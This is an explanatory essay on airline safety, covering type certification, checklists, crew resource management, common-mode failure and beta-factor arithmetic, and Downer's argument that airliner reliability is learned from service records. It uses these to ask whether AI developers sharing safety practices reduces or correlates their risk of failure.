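# Shared standards and shared failures in airline safety, and what they imply for AI safety practice

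## How airline safety is organised and what airlines share

Airline safety means preventing accidents in commercial passenger flying. It depends on manufacturers, which design and build aircraft; airlines, which fly and maintain them; government regulators, which approve both; and accident investigators, who work out what went wrong after a crash. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

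Flying has become far safer over the past half century, while airlines have come to work in increasingly similar ways. Crews at rival companies use similar checklists, take similar courses, answer to similar inspectors and fly the same few models of aircraft. This similarity also creates a risk, because a flaw in something all airlines use exposes them all. For example, one faulty design brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft within five months.

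When does sharing safety practices make an industry safer, and when does it expose every company to the same mistake at once? Which pattern better fits the companies developing advanced AI, which have begun to share safety practices?

### Who does what

A manufacturer must show that its design meets the regulator's rules, and then that its factory can consistently build aircraft to that design. An airline trains the crews, maintains the aircraft and runs the flights. Every scheduled US airline must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards in its own operation and checking that the remedies work. All 70 airlines met the March 2018 deadline, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

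According to the National Academies, one arm of the FAA deals with aircraft and their makers, while a separate Flight Standards Service oversees pilots and airlines. The NTSB, which is separate from the FAA, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

### One design, from approval to repair order

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner applies for a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, from the first briefing to approval of the factory. Early on, the FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that the aircraft must meet. If the existing rules do not cover a feature of the design, the FAA can write special conditions for it or accept another arrangement as equally safe. The manufacturer then drafts plans for showing that the design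 meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation.

FAA inspectors next check that the manufacturer's prototypes match its design, and the FAA authorises and oversees flight tests. The manufacturer's own staff may do part of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, which is called delegated certification. Once the design has met every requirement, the FAA issues the type certificate. A separate production certificate allows the factory to start mass production.

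Before it can carry passengers, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate as well as a type certificate for its design. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the individual aircraft to conform to its approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. The two certificates therefore cover different mistakes. The check on the individual aircraft should find a bolt that a worker left out, but it won't find a flaw in a design that the factory followed perfectly.

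Airworthiness certificates are issued by FAA inspectors and by people outside the agency whom it has authorised, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*. The FAA (2026) announced in July that Boeing could again issue the certificates itself for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after a period in which Boeing and the FAA had issued them in alternate weeks. A standard certificate has no fixed end date and stays valid as long as the aircraft matches its approved design and its owner maintains it properly, according to the FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*.

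Once an airliner is in service, a manufacturer that determines a fault in its product has caused any of 13 listed kinds of trouble generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA. The eCFR list includes engine failures and fires. It also includes multiple failures, such as the loss of more than one hydraulic system on a flight or the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument.

If the trouble is serious enough, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order covering every aircraft of the type. The eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) requires that the product have an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design, so a botched repair on one aircraft would not qualify. The directive may require an inspection, a repair, or a limit on how crews fly the aircraft, and an operator that ignores it breaks the law again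 with every flight. The directive still applies if the owner has modified the aircraft, but anyone may propose another fix that gives an acceptable level of safety. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* notes that, for aircraft built abroad, the FAA usually acts after the foreign regulator has found the problem.

The second condition reflects both the benefit and the risk of a shared design. One airline's bad experience can protect every other operator of the aircraft type, but only because their aircraft all have the same fault.

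### Procedures: the checklist

Airlines share four kinds of things: procedures, training, rules and audits, and physical designs or software. The evidence differs a good deal across these groups.

The clearest example of a shared procedure is the checklist, which lists the actions a crew must complete at a given stage of flight or in a given emergency. In *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), the aviation historian Walter Boyne cites a definition of it as a job aid "compensating for potential limits of human memory and attention". Either one crew member reads out each item and another replies with the action or status, or the crew sets up the aircraft from memory and then reads the list to confirm that nothing is missing.

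The standard checklist came out of a military accident. On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, reared up, stalled and fell back onto the field. Two of the five men aboard died of their injuries: Ployer Hill, the army pilot at the controls, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot. The board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), ruled out structural or engine failure. The aircraft crashed because a lock on the tail controls was still engaged at takeoff.

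The lock held the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose, in a slightly raised position. A pilot would not notice the effect during the takeoff run. In the air, the elevator's force grew with the square of the airspeed and drove the nose higher and higher. Pushing the control column forward made this worse by raising small tabs on the locked elevator. The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would discover the problem in time.

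The board left open three explanations for why the control lock was on: the crew never tried to release it, pressed the handle only part of the way, or pressed it fully but the mechanism stuck. A survivor's recollection in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls supports the first explanation. The Army Air Corps decided that the weak point was human memory. It wrote checklists for take-off, for flight, and for before and after landing, so that crews would check the lock while the aircraft was still on the ground.

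Air & Space Forces Magazine traces close relatives of the modern checklist back to a British fighter squadron in 1918, and the Royal Air Force still expected pilots to learn their drills by heart in 1937. The crash turned an occasional practice into a standard one. Boyne writes that the checklist has "almost unquestionably" saved thousands of lives since, which may well be true, but he gives no figures.

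### Training: crew resource management

A checklist helps a crew that has forgotten something, but it helps less when one pilot knows about a danger and the captain doesn't take it in. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people aboard. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-79-47* (1979) mainly blamed the captain for failing to keep proper track of the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how little fuel was left or not got their concern across to him.

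The NTSB listed five earlier accidents since 1972 in which either the whole crew had become absorbed in one problem and stopped monitoring the flight, or a junior officer's information had not reached the captain. It asked the FAA to direct its inspectors to urge airlines to train captains in a more participative style of management and the rest of the crew in assertiveness.

NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, had been studying the same problem. It held a workshop for the industry in 1979, where the training got its name, cockpit resource management, later changed to crew resource management (CRM). Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm report in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that the research behind the workshop had traced the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. United started the first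 comprehensive US programme in 1981, modelled on a course for corporate managers. Some pilots hated it and called it "charm school". Later versions dropped much of the psychological testing and dealt with flying: how to brief a crew, keep track of what the aircraft is doing, and break a chain of errors before it causes an accident.

Crew resource management (CRM) training is now compulsory for pilots and cabin crew. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a syllabus that covers communication, leadership, teamwork, decision making, workload, situation awareness, fatigue and stress. First officers learn to question a captain's decisions, and captains learn to expect this. The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) advises airlines to state in writing that pilots will not be penalised for raising appropriate questions. It also says that the training works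 best when it is based on clear standard procedures, which give everyone on the flight deck the same understanding of what should happen next. Since CRM relies partly on standard procedures such as checklists, the effects of checklists and CRM are hard to measure separately.

### Rules, audits and the aircraft themselves

Airlines in one country obey the same regulator, and many airlines around the world also pass the same audit, IOSA, run by their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Airlines that follow the same rules can still differ. According to the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), the safety-management rule defines "what" an airline must achieve "rather than 'how'", and each company designs its own system.

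Airlines and regulators also pool information about what goes wrong. ASIAS, a US programme for sharing safety data, draws on operators that account for 99 percent of the country's commercial airline operations. The FAA describes a case in which airlines shared a weakness because they used the same equipment, a device that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Reports from voluntary safety programmes showed that the device sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and that pilots were growing used to ignoring it. Analysts found the cause, a joint team from industry and government drew up two remedies, and reports of nuisance alerts fell.

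The last group is the aircraft and its software. A few manufacturers supply most of the world's airliners, so many aircraft are nearly identical. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) sees this as a strength because it lets people count how often a design actually fails. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied for that.

Mistakes spread differently through each of these. An airline can rewrite a checklist, and a crew may notice that a line in it makes no sense. Helmreich and colleagues found that CRM training courses bought from elsewhere had less effect than courses an airline developed to suit its own culture, and that American courses did much worse abroad. This makes a good course harder to copy, but presumably also slows the spread of a bad one. Software is the same in every aircraft that runs it, and the airline usually cannot change it.

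### Common-mode failure

Aircraft designers guard against breakdowns with redundancy, which means providing more than one way to do a job. For example, a twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine. If each engine rarely fails and the failures are independent, losing both on the same flight will be extremely rare. Independence means that the failure of one engine does not change the probability that the other fails.

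If a twin-engine aircraft flies into a flock of geese and birds go into both engines, the second engine gives no protection because the same event has hit both. This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems that people expected to fail separately fail from one shared cause.

Many things besides birds can make redundant parts fail together. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists a localised fire, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance, among other causes. If a mechanic fits the same part wrongly to both engines, for example, neither engine is a reliable backup for the other. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe.

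The idea also applies to whole aircraft and airlines. Two aircraft with the same software fault can crash on different continents, and two airlines that train their crews from the same mistaken manual are not independent either.

### Three ways to count

Three common measures of airline safety can give quite different results for the same year. *Accidents per million flights* depends heavily on what counts as an accident, since some tallies include any serious damage and others only fatal crashes. *Fatality risk* is the sum of the share of people aboard who died in each accident, divided by the total number of flights. This gives the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. *Death risk per boarding* is the number of passengers killed divided by the number who boarded, which gives the chance of death for a randomly chosen passenger.

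In an invented year with 10 million flights and 1 billion passengers, one aircraft crashes with 200 passengers aboard and half of them die. Another slides off a runway and is wrecked, but everyone survives. The accident rate is 0.2 per million flights. The fatality risk is 0.05 per million flights, because this measure counts each accident by the share of people aboard who died, which is half for the first and zero for the second. The death risk per boarding is 1 in 10 million. If the first aircraft had carried only 20 passengers and half of them had died, the first two figures would be the same, but the death risk per boarding would drop to 1 in 100 million.

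The FAA uses two of these measures for US airlines. Deaths per 100 million passengers, a rescaled version of death risk per boarding, fell 95 percent in the two decades to 2018, and fatality risk fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the second fall to joint work by industry and government "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The effect of a single kind of training is even harder to isolate. Helmreich and colleagues argued that accident rates could never settle whether CRM works, because accidents are too rare and the courses too varied. Researchers have had to observe crews' behaviour instead.

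## The probability of failure when safety practices are shared

Engineers calculate how much protection redundancy gives by multiplying probabilities. Suppose an aircraft has two channels, or sets of equipment that can each do the same job, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that period is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

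*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces redundancy to a 1956 treatise by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. Engineers soon found that redundancy also let them demonstrate far higher reliability on paper than they could in a laboratory, by multiplying the failure probabilities of the duplicate parts.

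Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and engineers can overlook a shared cause. On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash clogged and stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry had thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended below the ash cloud, and the crew landed at Jakarta.

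The shared cause can also be more mundane. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, describe an airliner whose four generator control devices sat close together in its belly, under a galley sink. The sink overflowed and ruined all four.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is a simple way to put shared causes into the arithmetic. It splits each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike both channels at once, and the rest strikes one channel only. If each channel fails with probability q, then:

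P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 0.0001 and β at 5 percent, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is about 0.000000009. The probability that both channels fail is about 0.000005, or one in 200,000. That is about 500 times what it would be if the channels were fully independent, even though 95 percent of each channel's failures are independent of the other channel.

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the first term, so a designer has more reason to spend money on reducing β than on adding channels. If failures were independent, a third identical channel would cut the risk to one in a trillion. In the simplest version of the model, the shared cause disables the third channel too, so the risk stays at about one in 200,000, while halving β would halve it.

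β is hard to estimate. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications for safety equipment, such as gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, at six oil and gas installations. The industry's handbook had put β at 5 to 7 percent, but the records pointed to 11 to 20 percent, which suggests that earlier calculations had been too optimistic. At 12 percent, the two channels above would fail together about 1,200 times as often as independent ones.

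Some installations had no shared failures in a given group of equipment, while others had a great many, so even a good average may be badly wrong for a particular site. Engineers can adjust β with a checklist of questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training, but the possible range depends on the method. One method from 1987 allows values from 0.01 to 30 percent. In the two-channel example, going from the lowest value to the highest multiplies the probability of joint failure by about 1,500.

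More data would improve the estimates, but good safety work leaves fewer failures to count. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report that US nuclear plants recorded 32.8 shared-cause failures a year between 1997 and 2001 and only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. They expect estimation to keep getting harder. A single β also averages over different causes of failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that the fraction of failures that affect several components depends heavily on the cause. For environmental causes, such as heat or debris, their starting estimates were two to three times the general figure.

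### Ten attempts

The same arithmetic applies to organisations. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of them each make one attempt at something dangerous, such as deploying an AI system whose failure nobody could correct afterwards (a critical attempt).

If ten organisations each work out their own safety practices and each fails independently with a probability of 4 percent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.96 to the tenth power, or 66.5 percent. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 33.5 percent. The chance that all ten fail is about one in 100 trillion.

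Now suppose they adopt the same practices, drawn from everything they have learned. Each organisation's chance of failing through its own mistake drops to 0.5 percent, but there is also a 0.5 percent chance that the practices contain a flaw that makes all ten fail. The probability that all ten succeed, avoiding both the shared flaw and their own mistakes, is 0.995 × 0.995¹⁰, or 94.6 percent. The chance of at least one failure has fallen to 5.4 percent, but the chance that all ten fail together has risen from almost zero to about one in 200.

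In this example, each organisation's total risk fell from 4 percent to about 1 percent, and at the same time the failures became correlated, so one organisation's failure now makes another's more likely. Holding each organisation's risk at 1 percent isolates the effect of correlation.

| Practices | Risk to each | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4% | 33.5% | negligible |
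| Separate | 1% | 9.6% | negligible |
| Shared, with some separate mistakes | about 1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Fully shared | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Most of the drop from 33.5 to 5.4 percent comes from the lower risk to each organisation, which would have brought the figure down to 9.6 percent without any correlation. So the example depends mainly on the assumption that sharing makes each attempt about four times safer. A gain that large is not guaranteed, though sharing could remove some drawbacks of variety. Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians who look after many different devices become less familiar with each one and may make more mistakes.

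The two "separate" rows are also idealised. Downer notes that designers from similar professional cultures tend to produce similar designs when given the same problem, and software teams that work apart can still produce programs that fail together. Organisations that share no documents might therefore have some of the same flaws anyway, in which case cooperating would reduce their independence less than the table implies.

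### When correlation helps and when it hurts

The effect of correlation is easiest to derive for two attempts that each fail with probability p. Adding the two risks gives 2p, but this counts the case in which both fail twice. Taking it away once gives:

P(at least one fails) = 2p − P(both fail)

If p stays fixed, increasing the chance that both attempts fail reduces the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. Correlation concentrates the same average number of failures into fewer occasions. With p at 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure is 1.99 percent if the attempts are independent and 1 percent if they always fail together.

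Three mathematicians at Boeing's research laboratories proved a version of this for any number of parts. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) considers parts that are "associated", which means roughly that learning that some of them work never makes the others less likely to work. The probability that all such parts work is at least as high as it would be if they were independent, and so is the probability that they all fail.

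Whether correlation between failures helps or harms reliability depends on how a system's parts are arranged. In a series system, every part must work, while in a parallel system, one working part is enough. In *STK3405*, their lecture notes for a University of Oslo course, Huseby and Dahl show that an engineer who wrongly assumes associated parts are independent will underestimate the reliability of a series system and overestimate that of a parallel one. Correlation therefore makes a system more reliable when any single failure is fatal, and less reliable when safety depends on at least one part working.

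In many real systems, the parts back each other up, but a single part can also cause the whole system to fail. An airliner's engines are like this, since any one of them can destroy the aircraft. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but shrapnel had cut all three hydraulic systems and the crew could barely steer.

Downer gives a hypothetical example of how this can make a redundant system less safe. An engine fails on one flight in ten, and in one of every ten failures it explodes and destroys the aircraft. The engines fail independently, and the aircraft can fly on one. The chance of losing the aircraft on a given flight, either to an explosion or because every engine has stopped, is about 2.8 percent with two engines and about 3.9 percent with four. The extra engines nearly eliminate the risk of losing all thrust,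 but they double the number of engines that can explode. Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777, which had far more reliable engines than those in the example, was safer with two.

Correlation would have opposite effects on this aircraft's two kinds of failure. If explosions tended to happen on the same flights, fewer flights would have one, but if ordinary failures did, more aircraft would lose all their thrust. Huseby and Dahl conclude that for mixed systems like this, nobody can say in general whether wrongly assuming independence overstates or understates the probability of failure.

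### How likely the common flaw can be

Sharing stops being worthwhile once the common flaw is probable enough, and the break-even point depends on which outcome matters. Let p be the risk of each separate attempt, s the risk of a separate mistake that remains after sharing, c the probability of the common flaw and n the number of attempts. Sharing reduces the chance of at least one failure as long as:

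c < 1 − ((1 − p) / (1 − s))ⁿ

In the example p is 4 percent, s is 0.5 percent and n is 10, which puts the break-even at about 30 percent. If any single failure would be fatal to everyone, the ten organisations should adopt common practices even if these have a one-in-four chance of containing a disastrous flaw, because with separate practices the chance that at least one organisation fails is one in three.

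The margin shrinks quickly if the organisations learn less from sharing. If sharing only cuts the risk of separate mistakes from 4 to 3 percent, the break-even falls to about 10 percent. If it doesn't cut that risk at all, any additional common flaw is a pure loss. With the original figures but two attempts instead of ten, the break-even is about 7 percent.

If safety requires only one of the ten to succeed, it fails only when all ten fail, which almost never happens when the attempts are separate. Sharing practices therefore makes failure more likely whenever the probability of a common flaw is above about one in 100 trillion, as it is for any real set of practices.

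### Why airline deaths add up

Deaths from airline accidents add up across crashes, so these accidents fit neither of these cases. A crash on one flight does not kill the people on other flights, and their survival does not undo the deaths it caused.

Suppose ten airlines each have a 1 percent chance per year of a crash that kills 100 people. The expected number of deaths, meaning the long-run average, is one a year for each airline and ten a year for all of them together. The total is the same however strongly the crashes are correlated, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

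Deaths vary more from year to year, however, when the airlines share a flaw. If the crashes are independent, about 90 percent of years pass without a crash, 9 percent have one and 0.4 percent have more than one. If all ten airlines share a single flaw and have no other risks, 99 percent of years pass without a crash and 1 percent have ten crashes and 1,000 deaths. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, rises from about 31 deaths a year to about 100.

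A regulator who wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore care about each airline's total risk, and not about the correlation between failures itself. In the example of ten attempts, sharing reduces the expected number of failures only while the probability of the common flaw stays below about 3.5 percent, a much stricter limit than the 30 percent that applies when a single failure is fatal. Correlation matters when losing everything at once is more than ten times as bad as a single loss, for example because nobody is left to recover from it.

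A good safety record is also less informative when failures are correlated. If crashes were independent, the ten airlines would have only a 13 percent chance of going 20 years without one. With a fully shared flaw, the chance would be 82 percent, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Twenty years without a crash would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the independent risks but weak evidence against a shared flaw.

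### When failures come one after another

So far every probability has been fixed and all the failures have been simultaneous, but in practice the risks change with time. Identical parts wear in similar ways, so they tend to fail at similar times. A backup can also fail while it sits idle. Downer reports that in 1995 the FAA criticised the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which used one slide most of the time and kept a second in reserve. The second slide was used so rarely that it could fail unnoticed, and the aircraft might then fly for a long time with no backup. McCormick and colleagues warn that analysts may lack the expertise to see what a novel design implies for safety, so estimates of the probability of a common flaw are probably least reliable when the practices are new.

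Time between failures can also improve safety, because the first failure may warn everyone else. Hauge and colleagues noticed that one root cause could produce a second failure well after the first, mainly because nobody had found or repaired the cause in between. They did not count these delayed failures, so their estimates of β may be low. In aviation, the regulator can use the time between failures to issue an airworthiness directive.

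Suppose the ten attempts with shared practices happen one after another, and that when the common flaw causes the first failure, there is a 90 percent chance that the other nine organisations fix it in time. The chance that all ten fail drops from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent, and the expected number of failures falls from about 0.1 to about 0.06. The chance of at least one failure is still 5.4 percent. The warning from a first failure is very valuable to airlines, which have millions of flights still to come, but it is no use if nobody can recover from that failure.

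## Why airliner reliability is learned from service and not from tests alone

To calculate how often two systems will fail together, engineers need to know how often each one fails alone. For most machines, they can count past failures. An army knows how reliable its rifles are because soldiers have fired them for years. But the manufacturer and the regulator have to predict a new airliner's reliability before it carries passengers. Downer argues that tests and models cannot support such a prediction, even though the predictions usually turn out to be right. He thinks they are right because new airliners are much more like earlier ones than they seem, so engineers can draw on the earlier airliners' service records.

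### The billion-hour requirement

The FAA expects each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, between failures. Regulators derived this number from a rough calculation. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours. If an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, each can be allowed only once per billion hours to keep the total at that rate.

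A single test system would have to run for over 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Even if it never failed in that time, the evidence would be weak, because a system that fails twice as often as the rule allows would still have a 14 percent chance of passing the same test. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets the rule, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 copies running side by side about 340 years.

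Engineers therefore estimate reliability by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts, but some device must detect a failure and switch to the backup. Downer points out that engineers can't keep adding backups for this device, since each would need a switching device of its own. At some point a single mechanism has to work without a backup, and no practical test can show that it meets the billion-hour standard.

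### The problem of relevance

A test is good evidence about real flights only if it resembles them in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. For example, to find out whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Downer reports that experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

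Some historians of engineering think this worry is overdone, because engineers want things that work and most of what they build does work, whatever philosophers think of their tests. Downer accepts this for ordinary machines. But predicting less than one failure in a billion hours means claiming to be almost certain, so even small doubts matter. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability requires engineers to anticipate events that are ten times rarer. Going from 99.99 to 99.999 percent, for example, means anticipating things that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000.

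Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts calculate a failure rate of one per billion hours and are 99 percent sure that their model leaves out nothing important. If it leaves something out, the true rate is one per million hours. The weighted average of the two cases is about 11 failures per billion hours. Ten of those 11 come from the 1 percent chance that the model is incomplete, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the total.

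Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessment can miss such errors. He calls an accident "rational" when it results from reasonable beliefs that happen to be wrong.

### Why airliners are reliable all the same

Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for 20 hours a day, so regulators' predictions can be compared with long service records. Downer finds that the two have matched for most modern types, although the predictions should often fail if regulators had only tests and models. He puts the number of Boeing 737 flights between 1976 and 2003 at about 232 million, which is roughly 350 million hours at an hour and a half each. This is too little to confirm a one-in-a-billion rate for any single system, but it is enough to check the overall target of one system-caused accident per ten million hours, which would allow about 35 accidents over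 that period.

In Downer's view, the FAA relies less on its tests than its paperwork implies. It looks at how earlier aircraft have performed, much as an insurer looks at past claims to set premiums. Once it is satisfied that the changes in a new model will do no harm, it assumes that the model will be about as reliable as the old ones.

This method requires new aircraft to resemble old ones, a norm that Downer calls design stability. Electronic flight controls and carbon-fibre composites were both expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades. They passed up other gains altogether. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015) describes a British proposal for an all-wing airliner that would carry its passengers inside the wing. Its designers claimed that it would halve operating costs, but airliners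 still have a tubular fuselage and swept wings.

Safety only partly explains this caution. In the 1980s General Electric flew a new type of propeller engine, and Boeing promised an airliner using it that would be twice as fuel-efficient as the Airbus A320. Spinardi and Slayton report that airlines worried about maintenance costs, oil prices fell, and General Electric was already selling plenty of its existing engines. Some of the stability that Downer credits to the pursuit of reliability may therefore come from commercial caution, which could disappear if the economics changed.

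The industry also investigates its accidents and records what it learns. Airliners today have rounded windows, for instance, because of the Comet crashes of the 1950s. Boeing collects such lessons in a book that its designers consult when starting a new aircraft. Many of the lessons are very specific, such as how metal cracks between rivets in a certain pattern when the part has a particular manufacturing fault and the air is damp and salty.

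A lesson that narrow is useful only if the next aircraft has similar rivets, so learning from accidents depends on stable designs. It also depends on long service, because a few thousand hours of testing would not reveal such a rare combination. Even with both, an industry that never investigated its crashes could predict its accident rate quite accurately but would have no way to reduce it.

Standardisation therefore helps the industry learn as well as spread good practice. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and that a hidden flaw causes one crash per million hours. If all 1,000 share one design, the first crash comes after four months on average, and a single investigation can lead to repairs on every aircraft. If they are split equally among ten designs, each with its own equally dangerous flaw, each flaw causes its first crash after 40 months on average, and investigators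 need ten crashes to find all ten. The drawback of the single design is that all 1,000 aircraft have the flaw until it is repaired, and the next crash is on average only four months away.

Regulators can't fully enforce these habits. They can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but Downer argues that no rule can precisely separate the two. Much depends on the judgement of people inside the manufacturer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because bolts were missing. Downer thought such a basic mistake suggested that Boeing's culture had become less able to support costly long-term choices about safety, though he cautioned against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

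### Concorde as a test case

Concorde, the supersonic airliner built by Britain and France, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner flying today. Flying that fast required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys, and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Many lessons from ordinary airliners therefore did not apply to it.

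On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over debris while taking off from Paris, caught fire and crashed. All 109 people aboard and four people on the ground died. According to Downer, one contributing factor was that Concorde's engines shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners.

Concorde had only one fatal crash in 27 years, but its crash rate was high because it made so few flights. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and Downer estimates that they made about 50,000 flights, which gives a rate of 20 fatal crashes per million flights. At that rate, the 737 would have crashed about 4,600 times over the same period.

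The estimate of 50,000 flights is probably too low. The 14 aircraft logged about 239,000 hours, so 50,000 flights would have averaged nearly five hours each, and even London to Barbados took less than four. A total of at least 60,000 is more plausible, which would lower the rate to 17 per million or less. That is still consistent with Downer's conclusion that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

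However, a single crash can't establish the rate with any precision. With one crash in 50,000 flights, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the record, runs from 0.5 to 111 per million. An aircraft type with a true rate of one crash per million flights would have a 5 percent chance of at least one crash in 50,000. So Concorde, which had no crashes before the accident, was probably more dangerous than other airliners, but the crash could have been bad luck.

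Concorde's few flight hours support Downer's argument better than its crash does. The whole fleet flew less than one four-thousandth of a billion hours, which would have been too few to show that the regulators' predictions were right even if no Concorde had ever crashed.

### Why the achievement may not transfer to reactors

Downer estimates that nuclear reactors need to be about as reliable per hour as airliners, since a meltdown does far more harm than a plane crash but there are far fewer reactors. About 400 reactors were operating in 2011. If all of them had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have logged about 200 million hours, a fifteenth of the three billion needed for 95 percent confidence that they are that reliable.

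Reactors also work on several principles, and builders adapt even reactors of the same model to local conditions such as earthquake risk. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the designs of those reactors had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that, by the same logic, years without an accident at one plant are poor evidence that another is safe. He concludes that success with airliners gives no reason to trust the calculations of nuclear regulators, who do have to rely on tests and models. He suggests that governments study and prepare for the consequences of a meltdown instead of dismissing it as too improbable.

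The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* draws a closer parallel between the development of large airliners and today's reactor industry, but it compares how the two industries innovate, not whether anyone can verify their safety. Building reactors to a standard design would make each one's experience more relevant to the others, but 1,000 identical reactors would still take about 340 years to accumulate three billion operating hours.

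The habit of learning from mistakes may transfer more easily. In a book review, Downer himself suggests that reactor control rooms and operating theatres could make better use of close calls, as airlines do. This could make a reactor safer even if nobody could prove how safe it was.

### The challenge from composite aircraft

The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, was the first airliner with a fuselage and wings made largely of carbon-fibre composite. Downer considers this consistent with design stability because military aircraft had used composites for decades. Slayton and Spinardi (2016), in *Radical innovation in scaling up*, found that many aviation engineers saw the change as radical. Downer answers that the engineers' reaction only shows how conservative the industry is. This makes his theory hard to test, because if engineers seeing a change as radical counts as evidence of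 stability, it is unclear what would count as evidence against stability.

The engineers had good reasons for concern. Manufacturers cut aluminium parts from existing metal, but they make a composite material and the part in a single process. Spinardi and Slayton argue that a much larger composite part is therefore effectively a different material, so experience with smaller parts may not carry over. In 2007 a former Boeing engineer, Vincent Weldon, warned the FAA that aluminium had "far fewer failure modes". Congress's auditors said in 2011 that experience with composite airframes was limited, but they also cited experts who saw the 787 as a new application of a known technology rather than a revolution.

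In a ground test in June 2009, Boeing applied simulated flight loads to a 787's wings. Titanium fasteners failed to transfer the load properly, and layers of the composite separated. Boeing's computer models had not predicted this, which supports Downer's distrust of models. But the test revealed the weakness two years before the aircraft carried passengers.

The engineering case for certifying aircraft partly by analysis rests on checks like this. Engineers test small samples of a material, then components, then full-size structures, and compare their calculations with the results at each stage. US rules also require the structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, so the calculations do not have to be exact.

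The 787 had no fatal crash until an Air India flight in 2025, according to Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, which uses Boeing's data. Downer could attribute that record to decades of military experience with composites, and the engineers could attribute it to the tests. But a strength margin protects only against errors in the loads and materials that engineers have thought to calculate, so it would not have protected the British Airways 747 from volcanic ash.

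## Studies of crews using checklists and crew resource management

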